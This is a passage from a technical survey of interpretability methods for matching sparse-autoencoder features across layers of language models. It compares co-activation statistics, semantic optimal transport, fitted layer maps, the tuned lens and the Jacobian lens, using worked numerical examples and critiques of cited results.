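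The first was the Pearson correlation between the two features' activations. The other three only use whether a feature is on or off, and Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as on when its activation was at least 20 percent of its maximum. If U is the set of tokens where the earlier (upstream) feature is on, and D the set where the later (downstream) feature is on, the measures are

Jaccard similarity = |U ∩ D| / |U ∪ D|

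sufficiency = |U ∩ D| / |U|

necessity = |U ∩ D| / |D|

Sufficiency is how often the downstream feature fires when the upstream one does, and necessity is how often the upstream feature fires when the downstream one does. Invented counts for a sample of 10 million tokens show how the two measures differ.

| Relation | Upstream on | Downstream on | Both on | Jaccard | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
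| Nearly the same feature | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Downstream is narrower | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Downstream is broader | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated, upstream very common | 5,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

Sufficiency and necessity can distinguish a narrower feature from a broader one, but Jaccard similarity and decoder cosine can't because both are symmetric.

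Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as "passed through" to the next layer if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some feature there. One chain for the word "panic" ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at every step. But by this rule, more than half of the features at each layer appeared or disappeared, and the share rose to 80 percent in the later layers. They suggest that early layers build up features for later use, after which the model drops them.

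The 0.95 threshold probably inflates these figures. A feature that splits evenly into two has a co-activation of only about 0.71 with each half, so the rule counts all three as having no counterpart. The experimenters chose the threshold by judging whether pairs of features seemed equivalent in meaning from their GPT-3.5 descriptions, some of which were wrong. One described a layer-0 feature as "words related to padding or cushioning" when it was active on "pad" and "pads". The feature's correlation of 0.99 with a layer-1 feature revealed the mistake. Some counterparts must also be missing because SAE training varies from run to run, as happens between SAEs trained on the same layer.

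Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the next layer's SAE had failed to learn the features that disappeared. They measured how much of the activation that this SAE could not reconstruct lay along the missing feature's decoder vector, and found no sign of the features there. However, the test would miss a concept whose direction had changed between layers. It would also miss a concept that the next SAE had split among several features, because those features would reconstruct it and it would not appear in the unreconstructed part. Balcells and colleagues mention splitting and merging as possible explanations.

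### Features that combine or specialise

Some downstream features resemble logical combinations of upstream ones. A layer-2 feature for Estonia had a necessity of at least 0.999 with two layer-1 features, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Balcells and colleagues interpret this as an approximate AND. They use sufficiency to find approximate ORs, such as a layer-1 feature for the word "Life" that was active whenever either of two narrower layer-0 features was active.

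These relations are weaker than real logic gates. High necessity means that the Estonia feature is on only where both upstream features are on, but a true AND also requires it to be on whenever they both are. If the upstream features were on together for 10,000 tokens and the Estonia feature for 200 of them, both necessities would still be 1. With high sufficiency, the downstream feature can still be on in many places where neither upstream feature is.

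Droste and colleagues use a score that comes closer to testing a combination. It asks whether a residual-stream feature s and an MLP feature u together predict a later residual-stream feature t better than they do separately:

score = (E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / sd(t)

Here E[t | s, u] is the average activation of t on tokens where s and u are both active, and sd(t) is the standard deviation of t. Suppose t averages 0.1 overall, 0.5 when s is active, 0.6 when u is active and 3 when both are, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is (3 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1) / 0.5 = 4. If s and u added their separate contributions, t would average 1 when both were active and the score would be 0. A common feature t with the same average everywhere would also score 0. When Droste and colleagues ablated the MLP feature in Pythia-160M, about one in seven of the triples that passed the filters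 showed a strong effect, so a triple that fires together is only a candidate for a causal link.

Features can also become more specific with depth. A layer-2 feature in GPT-2 was active on "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, and a related layer-4 feature was active mainly on "evidence" in court cases. Balcells and colleagues found such examples by linking features that are often active together into a network and searching it for tightly connected groups. They interpreted individual groups by hand, so it is unclear how common specialisation is. The layer-4 SAE would also produce this pattern if it happened to split a broad feature that the model itself had not changed.

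Balcells and colleagues tested whether correlated features influence each other by ablating upstream features and recording the change in downstream ones. For each similarity measure, they sampled feature pairs from ten similarity ranges at each pair of layers. The average effect grew with similarity on all four measures, most weakly for Jaccard, but they describe the measures as weak indicators of causal effect. One difficulty is redundancy. If two upstream features can each keep a downstream feature active, ablating only one may change nothing.

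Balcells and colleagues also tried decoder cosine similarity, but dropped it after early results were "not promising". They give no figures, so the comparison is weak. They suggest that combining geometric and statistical measures might work better than either kind alone.

### Where co-activation fails

Rare features cause the most obvious problem. If two features are each active on only one token in the sample, and it happens to be the same token, their correlation is 1. In a sample of 2 million tokens, at least 96 percent of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 were active together on ten tokens or fewer, and with 10 million tokens the share was still 86 percent. Most of these pairs are unrelated, but they are hard to distinguish from true matches between rare features.

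Balcells and colleagues compared their correlations with ones from 100 million tokens and found an average absolute difference of only 0.00019. Nearly all of the billions of correlations are close to zero in both samples, so the average could stay this small even if a few thousand high correlations between rare features were spurious.

Very common features cause the opposite problem. A feature that is on for half of all tokens has a necessity of about 0.5 with any unrelated downstream feature, as the last row of the table shows. Correlation avoids this, but common features can still be correlated for uninteresting reasons, such as both being active at line breaks. Lan and colleagues found that their measures of similarity between models rose considerably when they removed pairs of features whose top tokens were punctuation, spaces or padding. They also kept only pairs with at least one shared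 word among each feature's five most activating tokens. This check is sensible, but it discards features for abstract concepts with no typical word.

Co-activation also can't separate concepts that always occur together in the text. Suppose one feature stands for Cyrillic script and another for the Russian language. In a collection where all the Cyrillic text is Russian and all the Russian text is in Cyrillic, the two features are active on the same tokens and have a correlation near 1. Adding Bulgarian text, which is also written in Cyrillic, would separate them, but adding more text of the same kind wouldn't.

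Comparing activations token by token can also miss real matches. Attention moves information between positions, so a concept may be active on a name at layer 5 and on the following verb at layer 20. Two features could also be active on different examples of the same concept. If one is active on French recipes and the other on French news, they are never active on the same token, so their co-activation is 0, the same as for a French feature and a computer code feature. Knowing which contexts resemble each other would help in this case.

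### Features as distributions of contexts

Semantic optimal transport, the method of Cao and colleagues, describes a feature by the contexts in which it is most active. It treats two features as similar if their contexts are similar, even when they have no tokens in common. A context here is a token position and the activation vector the model computes there, which carries information about both the token and the preceding text.

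For each feature, Cao and colleagues keep the K token positions where its activation is highest, with K = 500 in their main experiments. If zₜ is the feature's activation at position t, that position gets the weight

wₜ = zₜ / Σₛ zₛ

where the sum runs over the K positions. The weights add up to 1, so the feature becomes a probability distribution over activation vectors. One can picture it as a cloud of 500 points, some heavier than others. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by the same number leaves the weights unchanged, so features from layers with very different activation sizes need no rescaling.

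The clouds of two features at different layers aren't directly comparable, because each lies on its own layer's activation manifold. Suppose a French feature is active on exactly the same tokens at layers 5 and 11, but layer 11 has longer vectors that point in other directions. The distance between the two clouds would be large even though the contexts are identical, because it would mostly measure the difference between the layers.

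Cao and colleagues therefore place both clouds in a shared reference space, with one vector per token position. To match features between layers 5 and 11, they use layer 11's activations for both. Each feature's contexts and their weights still come from its own layer's SAE, but the vector at each position comes from layer 11. The two French features then have identical clouds, so the distance between them is 0. They don't need to fit a map between the layers, because the model has already computed a layer-11 vector for every token.

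### The transport distance

The distance between two clouds is the lowest cost of turning one into the other by moving weight between points. This is the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport. Suvorikova and colleagues also used optimal transport to compare SAEs, but they moved weight between features, whereas here it moves between contexts. If rₚ is the reference vector of context p, and πₚᵩ is the weight moved from context p of one feature to context q of the other, the distance is

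D = min Σₚ Σᵩ πₚᵩ ‖rₚ − rᵩ‖

The minimum is over all non-negative plans π in which the amounts leaving each context p add up to p's weight in the first feature, and the amounts arriving at each context q add up to q's weight in the second.

Suppose for simplicity that all contexts lie on a line. Feature A fires at positions 0 and 1, feature B at 0.1 and 1.1, and feature C at 5 and 6, all with equal weights of one half. A shares no contexts with B or C, so its co-activation with both is 0. To turn A into B, the cheapest plan moves half the weight from 0 to 0.1 and half from 1 to 1.1:

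½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.1

Moving the weight from 0 to 1.1 and from 1 to 0.1 instead would give an average move of 1 unit. Turning A into C requires moving the weight 5 units on average, so the transport distance between them is 5. B is therefore the better match for A by this measure.

| Comparison | Co-activation | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0 | 5 |

This advantage comes entirely from position 0 being closer to 0.1 than to 5. If all distinct contexts were equally far apart, A would be as far from B as from C. The transport distance would then depend only on how much weight the two features place on the same tokens, and the method would be little more than another measure of co-activation.

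Cao and colleagues match each later-layer feature to the earlier-layer feature with the smallest distance from it. Several later-layer features may have the same match. Cao and colleagues also prove that estimation errors can't change a match if every distance is accurate to within half the gap between the best and second-best candidates. For feature A, that gap is 4.9, so errors of up to 2.4 wouldn't change its match. Matches with a small gap are less certain, and a researcher can flag them.

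Computing all the distances would be slow, because two SAEs with 16,384 features each have 268 million pairs, and each pair requires 250,000 distances between contexts when K is 500. Cao and colleagues therefore first compare the clouds' weighted averages, or centroids, and compute the transport distance only between each feature and the 25 candidates with the closest centroids. That reduces the 268 million pairs to about 410,000, though in a model with 2,304 dimensions the context distances alone still take about 380 times as many multiplications as all the decoder cosines. They compute the transport distance with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds a small smoothing term to the problem and then alternately rescales the rows and columns of the plan until their sums match the weights of the two clouds. This is much faster than solving the original problem exactly.

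### Results in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Cao and colleagues compared transport with nearest decoder cosine and SAE Match in the test described earlier, where a language model judges whether matched features have similar descriptions. Another baseline, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one. They trained their own TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and used public JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

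| SAEs and layers | Best weight-matching result | Attribution patching | Semantic optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 residual stream, 5 and 6 | 66% | 9% | 68% |
| GPT-2 residual stream, 5 and 11 | 22% | 11% | 23% |
| GPT-2 residual stream, 0 and 11 | 12% | 6% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP output, 12 and 13 | 20% | 27% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP output, 12 and 25 | 11% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP output, 0 and 25 | 8% | 12% | 35% |

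In Gemma, transport found two to three times as many similar pairs as the best baseline, but in GPT-2 it was only slightly better. This may be because the Gemma experiment used MLP outputs, which have no skip connection between them, and this handicaps decoder cosine but not a comparison of contexts. The GPT-2 experiment used the residual stream, where decoder cosine is better justified, so comparing contexts may add less. But the two experiments also used different models and types of SAE. Running the method on Gemma's public residual-stream SAEs would show which difference matters.

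The small gains in GPT-2 could easily be noise. With 100 features, the lead of two percentage points between layers 5 and 6 amounts to two features. Cao and colleagues report confidence intervals of about two points either way, but these come from repeating the judge's ratings on the same features, so they don't include the uncertainty from sampling the features. In a later test with the same settings, transport scored 72 percent instead of 68.

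The judging procedure may also favour transport. The language model wrote each description from the texts that most activate the feature, and transport compares the same kind of texts to choose matches. Decoder cosine does not use these texts. A method that matched contexts perfectly would score well even if the matched features had very different effects on the model. The large gap in Gemma is therefore good evidence that transport finds features with similar contexts, but weaker evidence that they are the same feature in any other sense.

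Cao and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to compare matches without knowing which method had produced them. The features were active on the equals sign in sums like "3 + 5 =", and the volunteers could see which of the 100 possible sums activated each one. This tested finer distinctions, such as whether a feature responds to a first number of 5 or to arithmetic in general. The volunteers preferred the transport matches by a wide margin. But all the features came from layer 19 of Gemma, so the test did not measure alignment between layers, and the volunteers were again judging the contexts in which features fire.

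The samples leave out many rare features. To qualify, a feature needed at least 30 activations in a sample of 128,000 tokens for GPT-2 or 1.28 million for Gemma. In GPT-2 this excludes any feature active less than about once in 4,300 tokens. For common features, 500 contexts may be a small part of what they respond to. If a feature is active on 1 percent of the Gemma tokens, the method compares only the strongest 4 percent of its activations.

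### Is transport needed?

A simpler method would compare only the centroids of the two clouds. For features A, B and C it gives the same answer as transport, since the centroids are at 0.5, 0.6 and 5.5. It can fail when a feature fires in several separate kinds of context. A feature D that fires at −4 and 5 also has its centroid at 0.5, so its centroid distance from A is 0, although its transport distance from A is 4.

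Cao and colleagues ran this simpler version as a control. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, 55 percent of its matches had similar descriptions, compared with 59 percent for transport and 20 percent for nearest decoder cosine. Nearly all of the improvement over cosine therefore came from describing features by their contexts in a shared space, not from comparing whole distributions. The centroid version did better than transport in two cases, between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma (40 percent against 34) and between layers 0 and 11 of GPT-2 (20 percent against 17). Transport did better in the test with sums, where a centroid could easily blur the differences between features.

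The method can also work with few contexts. When each feature was represented only by the context that activates it most (K = 1), 38 percent of the matches between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma had similar descriptions. The figure rose to 61 percent with 16 contexts and then levelled off. Between layers 12 and 25, it kept rising until K reached 256. In the two GPT-2 tests that ended at layer 11, K made little difference. A researcher with limited computing time could therefore start with centroids or a small K, then use the full method for features whose best candidates are nearly tied.

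### Grouping the features of a circuit

The same distance can simplify circuits. Researchers often group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand, which becomes impractical when a circuit has hundreds of features. Cao and colleagues instead compute the transport distance between every pair of features in the circuit. A standard clustering algorithm then repeatedly merges the closest groups until the chosen number of supernodes remains.

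Because a circuit can include features from every layer, Cao and colleagues used a different reference space, joining a token's activations at all layers into one long vector. To test the groups, they took six features from a supernode and had a language model describe what three of them had in common. Using only that description, a judge then had to pick out the other three when they were mixed with three from outside the supernode. Guessing would score about 0.5.

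| Method | Gemma 2 2B, 50 features | GPT-2, 50 features | Gemma 2 2B, 200 features | GPT-2, 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic optimal transport | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Centroids only | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Nearest decoder cosine | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| SAE Match distance | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Grouping by a language model | 0.58 | 0.65 | – | – |

Transport scored highest or tied for highest in every column, and it consistently beat the centroid version, which it had not done in the matching experiments. But a score of 0.60 is not far above what guessing would give, which means that many of the groups in the smaller Gemma circuits can't have had a clear common theme. The language model could not group the circuits of 200 features because their descriptions did not fit in its context window.

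Cao and colleagues also applied the method to a circuit for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", whose answer is Austin. They reduced 50 features to seven supernodes. Several of these resembled groups that people had made by hand on Neuronpedia, including one for Dallas and Texas and one for government. This is encouraging, but the comparison is informal and covers only one circuit.

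### How much depends on the reference space

Transport doesn't require directions to keep their meaning between layers, as decoder cosine does, but it does assume that distances in the reference space reflect similarity of meaning. The choice of layer can greatly affect the result. The choice of axes has no effect, because rotating the whole space leaves every distance unchanged.

Suppose a different layer represents each context on the line by only the digits after the decimal point. Features A and C are then both at 0, and B is at 0.1. The distance from A to C falls from 5 to 0, so C becomes a better match for A than B is, although all three features fire on the same tokens as before. A real model could show a milder version of this. Early layers hold a lot of information about the current token, so contexts there may be close because they contain the same word. Near the output, contexts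 may be close because the model predicts the same next word.

Cao and colleagues chose the later of the two layers as the reference space for matching because it was convenient, since its activations are already available for every token. Their experiments always use that layer, so they don't show whether the matches would hold up in another space. When layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B is the later layer, the reference space is the output of the model's final MLP, which may be a poor place to compare the meanings of features from layer 0. Their stability theorem shows that the distance changes little if the contexts move a little within a given space, but it doesn't show that a different space would give the same ranking.

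Repeating the matching with the earlier layer, or one from the middle of the model, as the reference space would be a useful test. It would take fairly little extra compute, because most of the compute goes into collecting activations, and a single run of the model gives the activations of all its layers. Matches that stay the same under several reference spaces would be more trustworthy.

Joining the vectors from all layers into one avoids having to choose a single layer, but layers with long vectors then dominate the distance between contexts. The squared distance between two contexts is the sum of the squared distances at each layer, so if differences between contexts are five times as large at the last layer as at the first, the last layer counts 25 times as much. Rescaling each layer's vectors to the same typical length would correct this.

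Massive activations could also distort the result. In LLaMA2-7B, a few tokens have an activation vector with one entry of about 2,600, while the other entries had a combined length of about 26 in the earlier example. If 1 percent of a feature's weight lies on such tokens and another feature has none there, moving that weight adds about 26 to the distance between the features, which could outweigh real differences across the other 99 percent. Leaving out the first token of each text would remove many of these cases. More generally, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line distance may not follow the curved shape of the activation manifold.

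### Similar contexts, different effects

Even with a perfect reference space, co-activation and transport would compare features only by when they are active. Neither method uses the decoder vectors, so two features that fire on the same tokens count as identical even if they add different vectors to the residual stream.

This is especially likely to matter between distant layers. Suppose a layer-0 feature and a layer-25 feature are both active on the word "San" in "San Francisco". The transport distance between them would be close to 0, even though the first could represent the word itself and the second could raise the probability that "Francisco" comes next. Liu and Deng found that in Llama-3.1-8B, encoder vectors matched input tokens in the early layers and decoder vectors matched output tokens in the late ones, which suggests that such pairs may be common. The match is useful to a researcher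 who wants to know where the model handles the phrase, but it could be misleading for steering. Adding the first vector might make the model behave as if "San" were in its input, while adding the second would make it output "Francisco".

Opposite concepts can also have similar contexts. Features for favourable and unfavourable film reviews are active on different texts, but those texts share a topic, a style and much of their vocabulary. If these similarities largely determine the distances in the reference space, transport may match the favourable feature at one layer with the unfavourable one at another. Co-activation would separate the two features, which are rarely active on the same tokens. When the two methods disagree like this, a researcher should read the contexts before accepting the match.

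Cao and colleagues argue that their matched features also play similar functional roles, because replacing features with their matches did little harm to next-token prediction. But their GPT-2 results showed that the increase in prediction loss barely separates good matches from bad ones. Evidence about function has to come from what the features write as well as when they fire. Within one layer, Li's rule combines the two by multiplying co-activation by decoder cosine similarity. Between layers, the same rule would reject true matches whose decoder directions had rotated, unless the researcher first corrected for the rotation.

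## Mapping one layer's activations onto another's before comparing

To correct for a rotation between two layers, a researcher can estimate how the model moves directions from one to the other and apply the same movement to the earlier decoder vector before computing the cosine. If M is a matrix that carries layer A's activations to layer B's, cos(vᵢ, wⱼ) becomes

cos(Mvᵢ, wⱼ)

In the example where a block swaps the coordinates for French and code, M is that swap, so it sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). Applying M raises the cosine between the two French features from 0 to 1 and lowers the cosine between French at layer A and code at layer B from 1 to 0. M is harder to find for a real model.

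### Moving decoder and encoder vectors

A layer map usually includes a constant offset as well as a matrix:

h_B ≈ Mh_A + m

The offset has no effect on a decoder vector v, because v represents a change in the activation. Mapping h + v instead of h changes the result by exactly Mv, since the offset cancels.

Encoder vectors need a different rule because they measure how strongly a feature is present, and that measurement should stay the same after mapping. If M has an inverse, e must therefore become (M⁻¹)ᵀe. For a rotation this equals Me, so the angle between the encoder and decoder vectors is preserved. Other maps can change that angle. Suppose M triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. If a feature's encoder and decoder vectors both equal (1, 1), the decoder vector becomes (3, 1) and the encoder vector becomes (1/3, 1), so their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6.

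Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used these rules to transfer whole SAEs from a small model to a larger one of the same family. They fitted one affine map from the small model to the large one and another back, adding a penalty when the two maps failed to undo each other. The first map transfers the decoder vectors, and the transpose of the second transfers the encoder vectors, which avoids computing an inverse.

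The moved SAEs were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. They were more useful as a starting point for training, where they cut the compute needed to reach about 90 percent explained variance by 30 to 50 percent in a pair of Pythia models. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to dimension, since an SAE from the small model can cover only part of the larger model's space. The same formulas apply between two layers of one model, where that problem doesn't arise.

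### Three ways to estimate the map

Orthogonal Procrustes, which Oskin used to measure rotation between layers, restricts M to a rotation or reflection. Affine regression allows any matrix and offset, and chooses them to minimise the average squared error in predicting h_B. Researchers usually add a ridge penalty to discourage large entries in M. The third choice for M is the average Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of h_B with respect to h_A, averaged over many tokens.

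| Map | What it preserves | What it can't represent or detect |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes rotation | All lengths and angles within layer A | Concepts that grow, shrink or merge |
| Affine regression | Whatever at layer A best predicts layer B | The difference between cause and correlation |
| Average Jacobian | The average effect of a small change at layer A | The effect of switching a concept fully on or off |

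A rotation preserves angles, so two layer-A features with a cosine similarity of 0.3 still have a cosine similarity of 0.3 after it is applied. A regression map or the Jacobian can instead send both features to nearly the same vector, which would be correct if the model had merged the concepts they represent and misleading otherwise.

All three maps can also hide a real change of meaning. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses Procrustes to separate changes in how a model represents a logic problem from the steps that solve it. This separation relies on explicit assumptions, including that deduction is non-linear and that facts remain facts throughout. Matching features requires a similar assumption. If a block turned the direction for "the question is in French" into the direction for "the answer should be in French", a fitted map would give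 these two features a cosine of 1.

### Correlation and effect

Regression and the Jacobian can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose the first coordinate at layer A stands for Cyrillic script, the second for the Russian language, and the third is empty. Suppose also that the two concepts always occur together, as in the earlier example, so that the first two coordinates are always equal. A block then adds twice the Cyrillic coordinate to the third. The Jacobian shows that the block used the Cyrillic coordinate, but regression can't separate the effects of the first two coordinates, and with a small ridge penalty it divides the weight equally between them.

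| Direction at layer A | Moved by Jacobian | Moved by regression |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic, (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) |
| Russian, (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) |

When the Jacobian maps the Cyrillic and Russian features to layer B, a layer-B feature with decoder vector (0, 0, 1) has a cosine of 0.89 with the Cyrillic feature and 0 with the Russian one. When regression maps them, both cosines are 0.82.

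In other cases, the average Jacobian misses a real connection. Suppose a coordinate is 0 when a concept is absent and 1 when it is present, and a block outputs 0 for values below 0.4 and 1 for values above 0.6, with a steep rise in between. No real token has a value between 0.4 and 0.6, so the derivative is 0 at every token, and so is the average Jacobian. Regression correctly captures the output's change from 0 to 1 when the concept appears.

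A result called Stein's lemma gives conditions under which the two methods agree. If x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and an invertible covariance Σ, and g is a differentiable function of x, then

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

The left side is an average gradient, and the right side is the vector of regression weights for predicting g from x. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use the lemma to motivate an approximation to an average Jacobian in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They caution that real activations aren't Gaussian and that a model's output depends on more than one activation vector. A coordinate that is always 0 or 1 is far from Gaussian, and in the Cyrillic example Σ has no inverse. Oskin measured weak agreement between an average Jacobian and a regression map, which suggests that such violations matter in practice.

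### Why a good fit proves little

Linear maps between neighbouring layers usually predict activations well, but much of this is due to the skip connection. The later activation is h_B = h_A + f, where h_A is the earlier activation and f is everything the blocks between the two layers add. A linear regression on h_A can reproduce h_A exactly, so all of its error comes from predicting f. If h_B has a total variance of 100, f has a variance of 10, and a linear map can explain 4 of those 10, then the unexplained variance is 6. The map therefore explains 94 percent of the variance in h_B but only 40 percent of the variance in f.

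*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) reports this pattern in pretrained models. It extends the Procrustes measure from rotations to all linear maps and applies it to consecutive layers. The fit is significantly worse when the previous layer's activation is subtracted from the next layer's. A study that reports a high R² for a layer map should therefore also report the R² from assuming that the activations don't change between layers, as Oskin did for concept directions.

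### The tuned lens

Affine maps for individual layers became a standard tool when researchers tried to read a model's prediction before its last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output weights to get a score for every possible next token. This assumes that the intermediate layer already uses the same directions as the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the method often failed. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

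The tuned lens first passes the activation through a learned matrix and offset for that layer, called a translator. Training starts each translator as the identity and adjusts it to bring the next-token probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The tuned lens's predictions were substantially more accurate than those of the logit lens.

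Belrose and colleagues also applied each translator to layers other than its own in Pythia 12B. Accuracy fell slightly at nearby layers and fell more where the covariances of the two layers differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Translators from layers with a few very large coordinates did worse on layers without them than the other way round.

Two translators could in principle map features from different layers into one space for comparison, but translators are trained only to predict the next token. When Gurnee and colleagues fitted tuned lenses to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the matrices in the first third of the network were close to the identity, and nearly all the improvement over the logit lens came from the offsets. Offsets don't affect decoder vectors, so comparing features through these translators would give almost the same cosines as comparing them directly. In later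 layers, the tuned lens tended to skip to the final answer. On a question that required identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", it gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network and mostly missed the intermediate step.

### Features that a linear map can predict

A layer map can also show whether a later layer's feature was already present in some form at an earlier layer. In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) fitted ridge regressions between residual-stream layers of Gemma 2 2B, using 250,000 tokens of text for training, validation and testing. They also limited the rank r of each map. A map of rank r can carry information along at most r independent directions, so varying r shows how many directions are useful.

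They scored the maps on individual SAE features instead of on whole activation vectors. For a layer-B decoder vector w, the actual and predicted projections are

actual = w · h_B

predicted = w · (Mh_A + m)

If the predicted projections explain nearly all the variance in the actual ones, Szablewski and Masiak say the model "linearly transported" the feature from the earlier layer. Otherwise, the blocks in between must have computed the feature non-linearly or brought it from another token. The test covered about 5 percent of the features at each layer, chosen for coherent meaning and clear effects, and used only tokens where the feature was active.

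Over short distances, many features had an R² above 0.95. That number fell as the distance grew, and it was lower for later target layers even over a single step. This is compatible with Fernando and Guitchounts' finding that late layers mostly keep directions fixed, because a layer can keep existing directions and still add many new features. Layer 21 was an unexplained exception to the decline with distance, as the average R² for its features was lowest when the source was ten layers earlier and rose again for sources further back.

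To estimate how many directions take part, they used canonical correlations. This analysis rescales both layers so that activations vary equally in every direction, then finds pairs of directions, one per layer, that predict each other best. If ρᵢ is the correlation of pair i, the effective dimension is

d_eff = (Σᵢ ρᵢ²)² / Σᵢ ρᵢ⁴

| Layers between source and target (target layer 10) | Effective dimension, out of 2,304 |
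|---|---|
| 1 | 2,198 |
| 7 | 1,453 |
| 10 | 1,291 |

The effective dimension measures how evenly predictability is spread across directions, not how strong it is. If every squared correlation were 0.1, the effective dimension would be the full 2,304, even though the map would explain only 10 percent of the rescaled variance. The rescaling also gives directions with almost no variance the same weight as directions that vary a lot. The table is good evidence that predictability becomes concentrated in fewer directions as the layers get farther apart, but it doesn't show that 1,291 dimensions are preserved unchanged across ten layers.

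Szablewski and Masiak then replaced the model's real activations with predicted ones and ran the later layers on them. They expressed the resulting increase in perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction error, as a share of the increase from setting the activations to zero. When they replaced activations at five of 256 positions, the share was below 1.2 percent for predictions across fewer than five layers and 7.1 percent across ten. When they replaced activations at every position, it was at most 13.5 percent. However, setting a whole activation to zero is so destructive that almost any reasonable substitute would look good by comparison. The average activation would have been a more informative baseline.

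A high R² also doesn't identify a counterpart. Suppose layer A has separate features for French and cooking, the map sends them to perpendicular unit vectors, and a layer-B feature for French recipes has the decoder vector

w = 0.6 (French) + 0.8 (cooking)

The map predicts w's projection perfectly, but w's highest cosine with any single moved feature is 0.8. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that their method counts such combinations as transport and so underestimates the number of new features. It is therefore best to use both R², which shows whether the information was linearly available at layer A, and the mapped cosine, which shows whether one feature held it.

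The experiments cover only one model, and they only test maps from a token's activation at one layer to the same token's activation at a later layer. The evaluation also measures how well a map predicts the projection w · h_B rather than feature activations. Because decoder vectors overlap, this projection includes contributions from other features, so a map may predict it well without predicting when the SAE feature is active.

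### Training SAEs on what the map misses

Instead of matching duplicate features after training, researchers can try to avoid learning them. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, choose several layers of a model, fit a ridge regression from each to the next, and subtract the prediction:

remainder = h_B − (Mh_A + m)

The later layer's SAE is trained on the part of that layer's activations, h_B, that a regression on the earlier layer's activations does not predict. h_B is then reconstructed by applying the regression map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the later SAE's output. The regressions explained a large fraction of the later layer's variance in both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, the fraction was smaller the further apart the layers were.

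Because h_B = h_A + f, regression always removes the h_A part, apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty. The remainder is the part of the blocks' output that h_A can't linearly predict. It includes the results of non-linear computation and information that attention brought from other tokens, but leaves out anything new that correlates with earlier content. If French text often mentions Paris, the map predicts some of the Paris direction whenever the text is French, and the later SAE receives only the difference between the actual value and that prediction. A feature in the remainder may therefore not mean the same as a similarly described feature in an ordinary SAE.

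The new dictionaries were somewhat less redundant. With 80 active features per token in Pythia, each decoder vector's highest cosine similarity with another averaged 0.189, down from 0.222. But they explained less of the original variance, 78 to 86 percent compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary SAEs. They preserved the model's predictions better when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at several Gemma layers with reconstructions in a single run. Prediction loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better on this test when very few features were active.

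Part of the advantage may come from using more active features. Each reconstruction includes the mapped reconstruction of the layer before it, so at the fourth chosen layer it can use four times as many active features as an ordinary SAE there. Small sets of features from the new SAEs predicted text categories more accurately than sets of the same size from ordinary SAEs, but ordinary SAEs were usually better for removing an unwanted attribute without harming useful information.

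### Comparing features by their effect on the output

Features from any two layers can also be compared in the space of the final layer. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues provides a suitable map for each layer:

J_l = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)]

Here t is the position of a small change at layer l, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average is over t, t′ and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J_l by the model's output weights gives one direction at layer l for each vocabulary token. A small change along a token's direction would, on average, make the model more likely to write that token. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity.

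Gurnee and colleagues designed the lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, but the same matrices can move decoder vectors. For features at layers A and B, the comparison is

cos(J_A vᵢ, J_B wⱼ)

This is the same reweighted cosine used to measure causal similarity within one layer, except that each feature uses its own layer's Jacobian. It compares features' average effects on the output rather than the concepts they represent. An early feature for an opening parenthesis and a late one for "a closing parenthesis comes next" might score highly, because both make a closing parenthesis more likely.

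Gurnee and colleagues found support for the Jacobian lens by intervening on the residual stream. In questions that require an unstated intermediate step, they removed the direction for the intermediate concept. Removing the Jacobian lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens direction. Exchanging one intermediate concept for another also changed the final answer more often with the Jacobian lens, in all three sizes of Claude model they tested. Even a Jacobian lens averaged over only ten prompts did better than the logit and tuned lenses.

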